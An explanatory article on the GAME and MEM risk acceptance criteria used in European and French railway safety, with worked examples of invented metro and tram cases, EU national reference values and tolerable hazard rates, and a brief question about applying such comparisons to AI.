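# GAME and MEM: judging new technical systems, from trains to AI, against existing risk

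## What it means to judge a new system against existing risk

GAME and MEM are two rules that European railway engineers use to decide whether a new technical system is safe enough to put into service. GAME stands for the French *globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent". It requires a new or modified system, taken as a whole, to be no less safe than comparable systems already running. Older texts call it GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". MEM stands for minimum endogenous mortality, the lowest death rate of any age group, and the rule limits how much risk a new system may add to that rate for an individual. Under both rules, engineers judge a new risk against risks that people already live with. Regulators make similar comparisons for driverless vehicles and medical devices, as do AI companies when they decide whether to release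 a powerful model.

In an example with invented figures, a city wants to replace a metro line that has drivers with a driverless one. Over the past ten years, ten people have died on the line, seven at the platform edge and three in collisions and derailments. With the same traffic, engineers expect nine deaths in the first ten years of the driverless line. Eight would be at the platform edge, where no driver watches the doors, and one would be in a collision or derailment.

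Under GAME, the city compares nine deaths with ten and may accept the new line. The platform edge has become more dangerous, but the word "globally" allows this if lower risk elsewhere offsets it. In *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Haugen and Rausand likewise write that the French rule applies to the overall level of risk, and that particular risks may be distributed differently from one system to the next.

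Under MEM, the city ignores the old line and calculates how much the new line adds to a regular passenger's yearly risk of death. If 200,000 people ride regularly and share the risk evenly, 0.9 deaths a year is 4.5 in a million for each of them. Haugen and Rausand give a MEM ceiling of 10 in a million, so the new line passes this test too.

The two rules give the same result here only because of the numbers chosen. If only two people had died on the old line, the new one would fail GAME but still pass MEM. If the nine deaths had occurred among 50,000 regular passengers, each would face a risk of 18 in a million a year, and the line would pass GAME but fail MEM.

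### Risk, hazard and accident

*Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making* (Berg, 2008) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. By this definition a safe metro can still kill people, and someone has to decide which risks are unacceptable. A risk acceptance criterion is a stated test for deciding this, and GAME and MEM are both ways of arriving at one.

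A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, which is the harmful event itself. Part 2 of *Railway Applications* (2017), a railway safety standard from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, gives an example. The hazard is a train passing a signal at danger and entering another train's route, and the accident would be a collision. The hazard occurs because the braking distance was too long, which in turn happened because the driver braked late or not at all. Safety equipment can still prevent the collision by ordering an emergency brake.

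Replacing the driver with software changes the bottom of this chain but not the top. Braking late creates the same hazard whether a computer or a driver does it, so engineers can compare the two lines. A fair comparison covers the whole railway, including any drivers. CENELEC excludes human operators and their actions from its definition of a "technical system", so a driver's mistakes count as part of the operation, while mistakes by the software that replaces the driver count as part of the equipment. Comparing only the equipment would therefore leave out the driver's mistakes and make the old line look safer than it is.

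Risk can also be measured for one person or for everyone exposed. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the system kills a given person, which is 4.5 in a million for the regular passenger above. Collective risk, which many authors call societal risk, is the expected harm to everyone exposed, here 0.9 deaths a year. If twice as many people ride and twice as many die, the collective risk doubles while the individual risk stays the same.

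Collective measures can also account for how many people die at once. Ten accidents with one death each and one accident with ten deaths give the same average, but regulators often treat the single large accident as worse. Under the Dutch limits for hazardous plants, as Berg reports them, an accident with ten deaths must happen less than once in 100,000 years and one with a hundred deaths less than once in ten million years, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

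### Relative, absolute and cost-based tests

A relative test, such as GAME, requires a new system to be at least as safe as an existing reference system. Its strictness depends entirely on that reference, so a new metro faces a more lenient limit in a city whose old metro is dangerous than in one whose old metro is very safe. Relative tests also exist outside railways. Berg found that a number of countries with nuclear power had set no numerical safety criteria and required only that a plant's risk be comparable to, or lower than, that of existing plants.

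An absolute test sets a fixed numerical limit. According to Berg, Dutch law caps the risk of premature death from a hazardous plant at one in a million per year for a person living nearby. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) quotes another example from the European Union rail rules then in force. If the failure of a technical system could lead directly to catastrophe, engineers need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running.

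MEM is an absolute test, although its limit is derived from an observed death rate. In Haugen and Rausand's summary, the starting point is the yearly risk of death from "technological facts", which include work, machines, transport, sport and do-it-yourself activities. In developed countries this risk is lowest for children aged 5 to 15, and MEM uses a value of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year for it. A new transport system may add at most one twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵. Existing risk is used only to derive this limit, which then applies equally to a metro, a tram or a monorail, regardless of what the new system replaces.

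The one twentieth is someone's choice and does not come from the mortality tables. The high-level goals for nuclear plants that Berg describes use a much smaller fraction, limiting the increase to about 0.1% of existing risks. The two percentages apply to different base rates, so the nuclear goals are not necessarily fifty times stricter, but the difference shows how much an absolute limit can depend on a judgement about what counts as a small addition.

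A cost-based test has no fixed stopping point. The main example is the British ALARP principle, which requires operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". It divides risks into an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region where no further reduction is required, and a wide region between them. In this middle region, according to the engineering consultancy Hatch's *Risk acceptance criteria for railway*, the operator must keep reducing risk until further reduction would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

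The invented metro's yearly risk of 4.5 in a million falls in the middle region of the British limits that Berg lists for people living near hazardous sites. Suppose that platform screen doors would prevent six of the eight expected deaths there. Haugen and Rausand give about 25 million Norwegian kroner as the value that Norway's transport sector sets on preventing one death, which would make the doors worth 150 million kroner over the decade. Under ALARP, the city would have to fit them unless they cost grossly more than that. GAME and MEM would not require the city to consider the doors, because the line already meets both criteria.

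### How the rules came into EN 50126

GAME comes from French practice for guided transport, which includes trains, metros and trams. MEM comes from German safety science, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive established ALARP. All three rules appear in EN 50126, the European standard for the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of railway systems.

CENELEC published the first edition of Part 1 in 1999 to give the rail sector a systematic way of managing these properties. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007) was a separate guide to applying it to safety. In 2017 a revised standard in two parts replaced both documents. GAME and MEM are now in Annex A, "ALARP, GAME, MEM", of Part 2 (EN 50126-2:2017). The 2017 edition is still current; CENELEC completed a review in May 2026 and confirmed it.

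Annex A of EN 50126 is "informative", which in standards means that it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. The standard therefore doesn't require any railway to use GAME or MEM, and it doesn't set safety targets for particular railway applications. The annex probably includes three national approaches because the standard had to serve CENELEC's 34 member countries and left the choice of targets to others.

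The main text offers three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable, the same three as in the EU's common safety method for railways, a mandatory procedure for assessing changes. Van Veen, who worked for the rail consultancy Lloyd's Register Rail Europe, illustrates them. If a law prescribes how quickly a train must be able to brake and the new train can do it, the engineer has followed a code of practice and no further argument is needed. If the design resembles something widely accepted as safe, such as a station platform, which builders have made in much the same way for more than 170 years, the comparison is enough. If neither applies, the engineer must estimate the risk explicitly. GAME fits most naturally with comparison with an existing design. A figure such as MEM's becomes useful when engineers have an explicit estimate and need something to compare it with.

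### The appeal of existing risk, and two assumptions

GAME and MEM are attractive partly because the city can apply them without agreeing on the monetary value of a human life. Haugen and Rausand report that commonly used values range from 1 to 15 million US dollars, with far higher ones in extreme offshore cases. The city also doesn't have to aim for zero risk. Van Veen observes that railways and their legislators like to aim for "zero error", which does not exist. An official who has accepted the driverless line under GAME can tell passengers, truthfully and simply, that the new trains should be no more dangerous than the ones they took last year.

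This approach has been criticised for nearly as long as risk has been studied quantitatively. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) gave the name "bootstrapping" to the search for historical precedents to guide future decisions. They concluded that no single number expresses acceptable risk for a society, because accepting a risk means choosing one option over others, and that choice depends on the alternatives. Schaerlaekens (2025), of the Government of Flanders, repeats the criticism in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, arguing that the method carries an old judgement forward without considering today's alternatives and so strongly favours the status quo.

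That criticism bears on an assumption behind both rules, that the existing risk was acceptable. Van Veen says the EU method's premise is that "the current situation is safe". He thinks this is true of Western European railways, because serious accidents there are very rare. The premise is less secure elsewhere. People may ride a dangerous metro because their city has no other, which shows only that they put up with the risk. In their slides, Haugen and Rausand distinguish an acceptable risk, which people are prepared to take much as it is, from a tolerable one, which they live with for the sake of some benefit and expect somebody to keep reducing. If a city treats a tolerable risk as acceptable, it preserves a level of danger that was supposed to fall. International nuclear guidance avoids this by setting stricter objectives for new plants than for existing ones. Berg cites objectives of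 one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one per 100,000 for future ones.

The rules also assume that old and new harms are of the same kind, and specialists disagree about how much differences matter. Berg approves of the Dutch practice of judging nuclear and chemical plants by the same limits, and calls the result an objective evaluation of diverse risks. Schaerlaekens thinks such uniformity can mislead. Officials in Flanders have applied a limit designed for major sites with dangerous substances to filling stations and wind turbines, which differ from those sites in scale and in the alternatives available. Both accounts treat deaths as equivalent, and Berg's uniformity seems right for comparing expected deaths. But Schaerlaekens has the better argument about whether the same total is worth accepting.

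The comparison is harder when the new system can fail in a way the old one could not. A software fault might send a wrong command to every train on the driverless line at once, which no single driver could do. Engineers can add that accident to the total of nine deaths only if they have thought of it and can estimate its probability. Van Veen warns that for a wholly new subject, most of the data will be educated guesses, and people can identify only the risks they can imagine.

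The driverless metro has an incumbent, the system or human activity that a new system replaces. So does a driverless car, which replaces a human driver. Some harms that people fear from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it, have no counterpart in any incumbent and don't appear in any accident record or mortality table. What can a regulator learn from GAME or MEM when an AI system has no incumbent?

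## French trains, metros and trams: no less safe than what exists

GAME is a legal requirement in France under Article 3 of the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), a decree on the safety of metros, trams and other guided public transport. Any new system, and any modified part of an old one, must give passengers, staff and third parties an overall level of safety at least equivalent to the existing level, taking account of changes in the state of the art. A project may instead match the safety level of comparable systems or subsystems, taking account of experience in running them. France now also applies GAME to automated road transport. STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, has a separate guide for this, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025).

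The previous decree, from 2003, had a simpler rule. Its Article 5, as reproduced in STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011), required the overall safety of new and modified systems to be at least equal to the existing level, or to that of existing systems providing comparable services. It mentioned neither the state of the art nor operating experience. Read literally, it would have let a builder in 2010 copy a tram from 1990, because the copy would be as safe as one already running. The 2017 wording would also require the builder to account for twenty years of improvements in standards.

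The transport authority that wants the new line chooses a "qualified body" to assess it. This body must be independent of the owner, designer, builder and operator. It judges whether the system can meet the Article 3 objective throughout its life, so it must examine maintenance and operating rules as well as the design. The prefect, who represents the state locally, then decides whether the line may open.

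### Standards before comparison

Engineers can show compliance by following STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide written with operators and manufacturers including RATP, SNCF and Alstom. The guide isn't binding, but a project that follows it is presumed to comply. A project may use another method if an independent assessor evaluates it and the state formally accepts it.

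A project must first comply with mandatory technical regulations. Beyond that, STRMTG accepts three kinds of proof, alone or in combination, of which it prefers conformity to recognised standards and technical guides. These are voluntary, but they set the lowest level of safety that a project can adopt without further justification. An engineer who departs from them must show that the alternative is equivalent. The relevant edition is the one in force when the project settles how it will prove its safety (for a new line, at the preliminary safety file), even if a newer standard is published later.

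A new system can be compared with an existing one if no relevant standard exists. GAME is named after this comparison, even though it comes second, after the use of standards. The order is probably sensible, since a good standard draws on experience with many systems rather than a single reference system.

If engineers use neither standards nor a reference system, they must analyse the risk of each potential accident explicitly and show that the system meets a safety objective fixed beforehand. Innovations usually take this route because there may be nothing to compare them with. GAME still applies as a legal objective, but somebody has to choose the target instead of deriving it from a comparison. Since April 2025 the decree has also provided for a special innovation file. According to STRMTG's *Modifications du décret STPG* (2025), the file lets a prefect authorise trials before a product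 goes on sale, provided the file demonstrates no loss of safety for third parties or any passengers involved.

STRMTG considers a purely quantitative proof unsuitable for a whole transport system because too many factors interact, but thinks that numbers may be the best method for a single function. The invented driverless metro therefore could not open solely because it has nine expected deaths against ten on the old line. The city would also have to show which measures control each hazard and why they suffice.

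### Limits on "globally"

"Globally" means, first, that engineers must examine the system as a whole. They start from a generic list of potential accidents, such as collisions, derailments and trains striking people, and derive safety requirements for each subsystem and each interface between subsystems. STRMTG treats every transport system as unique because its interfaces and surroundings are unique. A door and a platform may each be safe and still leave a dangerous gap between them, so proving that each part is safe does not prove that the whole system is.

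"Globally" also allows some trade-offs, though fewer than the word suggests. A city cannot, for example, offset a tram's risks with the lives saved by modal shift, the movement of travellers from one kind of transport to another. Suppose a new tram line would take enough drivers off the road to prevent five deaths in a decade. If the city could count those five lives, it could accept a tram expected to kill four more people than existing trams do and still report an improvement. STRMTG forbids this because it would inevitably lower the safety of future guided transport.

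The argument for counting the five lives saved holds only when a strict standard makes the line too expensive to build, because people then stay in their cars. GAME has no way to weigh that loss of life. If the city can afford either of two trams, the safer one would take the same drivers off the road, so the five lives are no reason to choose the more dangerous one.

The other exclusion concerns accidents that can kill many people at once. STRMTG classes derailments, collisions and fires as collective accidents, and a tram hitting a pedestrian or a train dragging a passenger as individual ones. A project may not offset higher collective risk with lower individual risk. The ban does not apply to the invented metro, because its extra risk is at the platform edge and collisions become rarer. If the new line instead had four deaths at the platform edge and four in collisions, one more collision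 death than the old line, the ban would stop it even though it would have two fewer deaths in total.

STRMTG justifies the ban by the severity of collective accidents and by their potential effect in the media, which it calls an aversion phenomenon. A count of expected deaths already includes much of the severity, so the case for the ban depends largely on aversion. The Dutch limits that Berg reports also give large accidents extra weight, but they use a formula, whereas the French ban allows no trade-off at all. The ban is useful in practice because it prevents a designer from answering a doubt about the brakes by pointing to better platform markings.

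The invented metro would probably still have trouble at the platform edge. Where the measures do not cover every identified risk, STRMTG asks for compensating measures that demonstrate safety for each potential accident. These can be structural, such as platform screen doors, or operational, such as an extra maintenance check. STRMTG's 2011 guide expressly allowed some balancing across a group of accidents when safety fell short on one of them, but the 2022 guide has no such passage. In French practice, GAME is therefore closer to a test of each accident than to a comparison of totals.

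### Which systems can serve as a reference

When a project relies on comparison, its reference system determines how safe the new system has to be. A designer free to choose any reference could pick a poor one, so STRMTG requires the reference to have run for at least two years with a favourable record, meaning that no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. In 2011 it asked only that the system be in operation and, for French systems, that no shortcoming had come to light.

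Two years is a short time for observing rare accidents. If a tram line has a fatal derailment once every twenty years on average, about nine in ten two-year periods will pass without one. Engineers can learn more from near-accidents, which are more frequent, as long as people report them. The 2025 amendment helps by requiring operators, infrastructure managers and manufacturers who discover a risk from defective safety components to correct what they can and immediately tell the others concerned, including the technical service. STRMTG links this duty to a recommendation that investigators made after a metro derailed at Barbès station in Paris.

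The reference must also resemble the new system in type and use. Engineers compare a metro with a metro and a tram with a tram, under similar operating conditions, although they can adapt this rule for functions that metros and trams share. STRMTG doubts that a comparable system always exists for the way a tramway fits into a city's streets, because the danger at a junction depends on local traffic, speeds and road users. A project may use different references for different subsystems, but preferably few of them. If a tram combines the doors of one model with the brakes of another, no single predecessor's safety record covers the two working together.

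The reference system should be in France or, failing that, elsewhere in the EU or in a country with equivalent rules under an agreement with the EU. For a foreign system, the authorities look for an independent assessment by a body that France has approved or accredited, against rules that the French state recognises. If any of these is missing, they decide case by case.

A reference that passes all these tests can still be out of date. Engineers must list every difference between current standards and those the reference system's designers followed, then remove or justify each one. STRMTG also prefers recently opened systems as references. This reduces the problem, but a newer system has had less time for its faults to appear. Finally, matching a reference system is never enough if that system's safety is unsatisfactory.

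### A tram with new doors

The guide's sample table for recording the proof has a single example, which is whether vehicle doors detect an obstruction. The doors conform to EN 14752, a European standard for train doors, so there is no gap to record and the item is closed. A comparison is needed only if a standard doesn't settle the matter, as in the following invented case.

Suppose a manufacturer offers a tram whose doors detect trapped objects with an optical sensor, while its previous model used a pressure-sensitive rubber edge. The new doors meet the standard, but the standard does not cover this kind of sensor. The manufacturer therefore proposes its previous model as the reference for obstacle detection. That model has run for six years in another French city, on similar streets and with drivers who close the doors in the same way, and nobody has reported an accident or near-accident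 that revealed a door defect.

The engineers now look for gaps in the equipment and in its conditions of use and maintenance. STRMTG requires them to identify every gap, and they find two. The optical sensor sometimes misses thin objects such as bag straps, and it works badly when its lens is dirty, a problem the rubber edge never had.

They can assess the first gap with numbers, because detection is a single function. Suppose the doors close on something 2,000 times a year across the fleet. The rubber edge misses one object in 1,000, or two a year, and the optical sensor misses three in 1,000, or six a year. If drivers notice nine out of ten of the missed objects before moving off, the old trams would depart with something trapped 0.2 times a year and the new ones 0.6 times. This would happen three times as often with the new doors, so the project fails the comparison.

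The manufacturer adds a second sensor that catches three quarters of what the first one misses. That brings the figure down to 0.15 a year, slightly better than the reference, provided the second sensor works in the conditions where the first fails. For the dirty lens, the operator adds daily cleaning and a test to the maintenance rules. The qualified body checks the evidence and looks for gaps the engineers missed, and the item in the table can then be closed.

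The manufacturer could have tried to leave the doors alone and point to the new tram's better brakes instead. The ban on offsetting would not have prevented this, because a dragged passenger is an individual accident and a collision is a collective one. But the argument would have been weak, since better brakes do little for a passenger whose strap is caught. The ban would have applied if the brakes had been worse than the reference, and no improvement to the doors could then have compensated for them.

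### The European rules for individual changes

Trains on the EU's main networks come under Regulation 402/2013, the common safety method. It replaced the regulation that was in force when van Veen first described the method's three routes to acceptance. The French guide offers the same three routes, but the regulation does not rank standards above comparison and lets engineers choose any of the three.

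Its conditions for a reference system are close to the French ones. The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use and have similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings. It must also still qualify for approval in the country where the change takes place, which has much the same effect as the state-of-the-art clause in the French decree. There is no minimum of two years in service. If the new system deviates from the reference, the engineer must show that it is at least as safe, using another reference or one of the other routes.

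Since a 2015 amendment, the regulation has set two numerical design targets for technical failures whose risk engineers estimate explicitly. The earlier limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour now applies to failures that could lead directly to an accident that affects many people and kills several. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷, or one failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running.

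Both targets are absolute and hard to verify by observation. Van Veen questions whether testing would reveal a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred trains running day and night would take more than eleven years to produce one expected failure. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that a system meets its target. Like the French guide, the regulation applies such figures to functions, not to a whole railway.

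### National reference values

EU law also applies a version of GAME to entire countries. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) introduced national reference values so that railway safety would not decline in any member state. Each value is the highest tolerable level of one kind of risk in one country. The EU's railway agency calculates it from that country's accident record, which in effect serves as the reference system. The decision excludes metros and trams.

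The values measure deaths and serious injuries relative to traffic, with ten serious injuries counted as one death. There are separate values for passengers, staff, level-crossing users, trespassers, "others" and society as a whole. "Others" are people who fit none of the named groups, such as someone on a platform who isn't travelling.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2012* (2012) gives values for "others" ranging from 2.41 per billion train-kilometres in the Czech Republic and Slovakia to 14.5 in Slovenia. The values for passengers vary far more, from 2.73 in the United Kingdom to 170 in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 11 December 2013 amending Decision 2012/226/EU* (2013), which contains the current set, recalculated some values for three countries and added Croatia.

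| Country | Passengers, 2012 set | Passengers, current set | "Others", 2012 set | "Others", current set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.73 | 2.73 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Germany | 8.13 | 8.13 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| France | 22.5 | 22.5 | 7.71 | 7.71 |
| Slovenia | 25.3 | 25.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Slovakia | 35.8 | 62.1 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Romania | 170 | 57.4 | 4.51 | 2.83 |
| Bulgaria | 170 | 207 | 4.51 | 35.47 |

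The figures are deaths and weighted serious injuries per billion train-kilometres, counting only passenger trains in the passenger columns.

Bulgaria's limit for "others" rose almost eightfold, although its railways had not suddenly become more dangerous. The European Commission explains that some earlier values for Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia came from inconsistent data or from other countries' figures. In the current set, the highest value is nearly fifteen times the lowest, and Croatia's value for "others" is an average of its neighbours' values. A baseline can therefore change greatly because of how officials keep records, even when safety on the railways has not changed.

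The method was also supposed to narrow the differences in safety between countries. Alongside the national values, it sets a common target equal to the highest national value or ten times the European average, whichever is lower. *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST* (2022), by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), found that no country's value exceeded ten times the average. The common target therefore equalled the highest national value and gave the worst-performing country no reason to improve. With a multiplier of five, between one and five countries would have faced a stricter limit, depending on the category.

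ERA checks each country every year. A country passes if its latest year is within the reference value or its five-year average exceeds that value by no more than 20%. If a country fails, ERA leaves out the worst single accident of the period, provided it was more severe than any in the baseline years. ERA then checks for repeated failures and for a statistically significant rise in the number of accidents. At most, the country must explain itself to the Commission and, if appropriate, submit a plan for improvement.

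The averages also give disasters less weight. Under the European Commission's formula, each year's weight is the inverse of its distance from the ordinary average, so unusual years count for less. If a country has five years at 10 and one at 40, the ordinary average is 15. Each normal year is 5 away from that average and gets a weight of 1/5, while the bad year is 25 away and gets 1/25. The weighted average is about 11.2. There is a statistical reason for this, because one rare accident reveals little about a trend. Still, the European check may leave the worst collision out of the count, whereas French engineers are not allowed to offset a greater risk of collisions at all.

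The baseline is also out of date. It uses data from 2004 to 2009, and railways have become much safer since. ERA repeated part of its 2020 assessment with a hypothetical baseline from 2013 to 2017. At the second step of the check, the old values gave 11 negative results and the newer ones gave 31, but only three results were negative under both. For passengers, the old values gave no negative results, while the newer ones gave 14 across the two passenger measures. But for "others", the old values gave more negative results than the newer ones, seven compared with three.

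Poor early records may explain some of those alarms about "others". In ERA's *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023), Czechia, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia showed a possible deterioration in this category, but countries had under-reported such casualties in some of the baseline years. Governments have tended to dispute the results. Of 17 explanatory reports from 2014 to 2019 that ERA could find, about three quarters blamed the method and 59% concluded that safety had not deteriorated.

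ERA has repeatedly recommended new reference values, but its *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025) still used the old set. A note accompanying the 2026 report lists outdated values among the method's known weaknesses.

### Whether the present is safe enough to copy

Van Veen objected that the EU method assumes today's railways are already safe. The same objection applies to any rule that requires new systems to be no less safe than existing ones. Even for Western Europe, he did not expect the assumption to remain true automatically as rail systems grew more complex.

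Under the French tests, a project cannot presume that its reference is safe, because the authorities must accept the reference and can reject one with a known defect. The invented city's old metro, with three deaths in collisions and derailments in ten years, would probably fail as a reference for its own replacement. The city would then have to use a better metro or current standards, and would never compare nine deaths with ten. The state-of-the-art clause also counters baseline drift, in which each new system is slightly less safe than the last one accepted.

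This reply works only for defects that somebody has noticed. If all trams of one type share a hazard that has not yet caused an accident or near-accident, they will all have favourable records, and standards writers will have no reason to address the hazard. The next tram with the same hazard would then pass the French procedure.

The national reference values lack even this screening. A country's record from 2004 to 2009 became its limit whether or not anyone thought the record satisfactory. ERA has suggested a moving baseline, for example the six years before those under assessment, which would reveal recent setbacks that a comparison with the old values misses. A slow decline would be harder to detect, because each new baseline would include part of it.

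## Minimum endogenous mortality: a limit taken from the safest age group

MEM needs no reference system, so a city can use it without deciding whether an old metro is good enough to copy, and even where no railway has run before. MEM began as a German rule and now appears in a worldwide standard, IEC 62278-2, which the International Electrotechnical Commission derived from the European EN 50126 and published in July 2025. IEC (2025) presents ALARP, GAME and MEM as examples of risk acceptance criteria, again in an informative annex. IEC plans no change to the text before 2028.

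### From a death rate to a limit

A person's yearly risk of dying is high just after birth, falls during childhood and rises again from adolescence. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, put the minimum at about age 10 and note that this pattern holds from one generation to the next, although the rates change. The rule's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for ages 5 to 15 means one death a year among 5,000 children.

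The rule uses the lowest rate because an added risk that is small for the safest people is proportionally even smaller for everyone else. An extra risk of 10⁻⁵ a year raises a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ by 5%. For an old person with a yearly risk of 2%, the same addition is a relative increase of 0.05%. The children need not be passengers, because the rule uses only their death rate.

According to Junietz and colleagues, the limit is one twentieth because people normally face risks from several technical systems. The resulting limit of 10⁻⁵ means one death a year among 100,000 regular users.

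Twenty systems that each used their full allowance would together cause 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, which equals the whole minimum. MEM therefore limits the risk from each new system but not their combined risk. This probably matters little as long as most systems are much safer than the limit, but the rule includes no way to check that they are.

Rail engineers usually trace the idea to Albert Kuhlmann, who headed the German inspection organisation TÜV Rheinland. According to the publisher's account of his *Introduction to Safety Science* (Kuhlmann, 1986), safety technology had long relied on evidence from actual accidents and met new problems when large-scale technologies arrived. A limit based on mortality suits that situation because engineers can set it before the first accident.

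### Which deaths count as endogenous

Demographers usually call a death endogenous if its cause is inside the body, such as a congenital defect or ageing, and exogenous if the cause is external, such as an accident. The rail rule almost reverses this usage if, as Haugen and Rausand say, its rate covers only deaths from "technological facts". Junietz and colleagues instead use ordinary mortality rates by age and sex, which include deaths from every cause.

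The standard's wording describes technical deaths, but its figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴ most likely counts all deaths, so MEM in practice means the lowest death rate from all causes. Junietz and colleagues date the figure to the 1980s, and their own calculation with newer tables implies a total rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter as high. Even a fall of three quarters in about thirty years is steep. If the old figure had covered only technical deaths, and these had been half of all deaths at that age, the total would have been 4 × 10⁻⁴ and would have had to fall by seven eighths over the same period.

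Whether the baseline includes all deaths or only those caused by technology affects both the limit and the reason for dividing by twenty. If technology caused 40% of deaths at age 10, a limit based on technical deaths alone would be 40% of the usual one. The twentieth would then be an equal share of the harm that technology already does. When the baseline includes all deaths, the twentieth is just a fraction that someone judged to be small enough.

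### Injuries and large accidents

The 1999 edition of EN 50126 also limited injuries. A new system could cause at most 10⁻⁴ serious injuries and 10⁻³ minor ones per person per year. For the invented metro with 200,000 regular passengers, this would allow 20 serious and 200 minor injuries a year, in addition to two deaths.

Each step down in severity multiplies the permitted frequency by ten. The EU uses a similar convention in its national reference values, where ten serious injuries count as one death. Junietz and colleagues also assume a factor of ten between neighbouring severity classes of road accident, but point out that there is no standard way to weight them.

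None of these limits depends on how many people die in one accident. A passenger with a yearly risk of 10⁻⁵ has the same chance of dying whether the likely accident is a fall from the platform or a collision that kills 300. The MEM annex therefore adds differential risk aversion, a curve that lowers the tolerable individual risk for systems whose accidents could kill many people. The IEC kept a figure with this curve in the 2025 standard.

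Suppose the limit stays at 10⁻⁵ for accidents with up to 100 deaths and then falls in inverse proportion to the number killed, so that for N deaths it is 10⁻⁵ × 100/N. A train whose worst accident could kill 500 people would have to meet a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶, five times stricter than the ordinary one.

The idea is older than the rail standards. According to *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014), Farmer introduced a form of it in the early days of safety analysis, together with a well-known diagram of accident frequency and severity. Momal considers the approach especially suitable where engineers can make an accident rarer but not less severe, as in nuclear safety. On railways, engineers can also reduce severity, because lower speeds and stronger carriages mean fewer deaths in a collision.

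How much stricter the limit should become is a matter of policy. Berg reports Dutch limits for hazardous plants that follow F = 10⁻³/N², where F is the highest permitted yearly frequency of an accident with N deaths. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would divide by N instead of N². Sykora et al. (2018) describe the public aversion behind such rules as "supposed", and note that the rules give regulators grounds to require safety spending where other criteria would not.

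### From a yearly limit to a hazard rate

A brake designer can do little with a yearly limit for passengers and needs a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate at which a dangerous state of the system may occur. A hazard can be defined quite broadly. Berg cites an example from rail signalling, where the hazard is the failure of a level crossing to protect the public from a train, whatever the technical cause.

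Under a 2007 CENELEC report on allocating safety requirements, the railway authority identifies the hazards and derives these rates, and the supplier then designs equipment to meet them. CENELEC leaves the underlying risk criterion to national or European law, and MEM is one candidate.

A commuter who spends half an hour on the metro in each direction on 220 working days a year is exposed for 220 hours. Dividing the yearly limit of 10⁻⁵ by those hours gives about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Berg quotes an example criterion for Norwegian offshore platforms of fewer than ten deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is more than twice the commuter's limit.

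If the engineers have identified 50 hazards and divide the budget equally, each hazard may add 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to this commuter's risk of death. But a hazard doesn't always lead to an accident, and an accident doesn't always kill everyone aboard. If each hazard would kill the commuter one time in ten, the tolerable hazard rate is ten times the tolerable death rate, or about 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is once in about 12,500 years of continuous running.

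The calculation can be written as:

tolerable hazard rate = R / (T × n × p)

Here R is the yearly risk limit, T the hours of exposure per year, n the number of hazards and p the probability that a hazard kills the passenger when it occurs. The result is a rate per hour, whereas p has no unit. The IEC lists confusing rates with probabilities in an annex on common mistakes.

Engineers translate the rate into a safety integrity level, one of four classes that determine how rigorously they must develop and check a safety function. In Berg's table, rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ per hour belong to level 4, the strictest, and rates from 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ to level 3. The commuter's 50 hazards therefore all require level 4.

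That result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a hazard killed the commuter one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, the tolerable rate would rise to 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ and level 3 would be enough. For an attendant who worked aboard for 1,600 hours a year, the tolerable rate would fall to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, about a seventh of the commuter's. Engineers could also give more of the budget to the hazards that are hardest to control, instead of dividing it equally.

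The probability p is usually the hardest to estimate. For collisions between driverless trains and obstacles, *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) lists what an explicit risk calculation requires besides the detection system's performance: the timetable, braking properties, route shape, likelihood of obstacles, load and consequences of a collision. A rate given to two significant figures can therefore depend on a p that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

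### MEM beside GAME and ALARP

Soon after the first edition of EN 50126, German engineers were discussing where such rates come from. Wigger (2001), in *Experience with safety integrity level (SIL) allocation in railway applications*, wrote that the new European standards had brought a probabilistic approach to railway technology. Schäbe (2001), in *Different principles used for determination of tolerable hazard rates*, discussed the principles behind the rates.

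GAME and MEM require different data. In a 2001 report, CENELEC explains that methods similar to GAMAB derive hazard rates from the performance of existing systems and do not explicitly calculate the resulting risk. If the old brakes failed once in 100 million hours, the new ones must do at least as well, and this can be checked without knowing how many passengers a brake failure kills. MEM requires that number, but it doesn't require data on an existing system. ALARP also requires the cost of each possible improvement.

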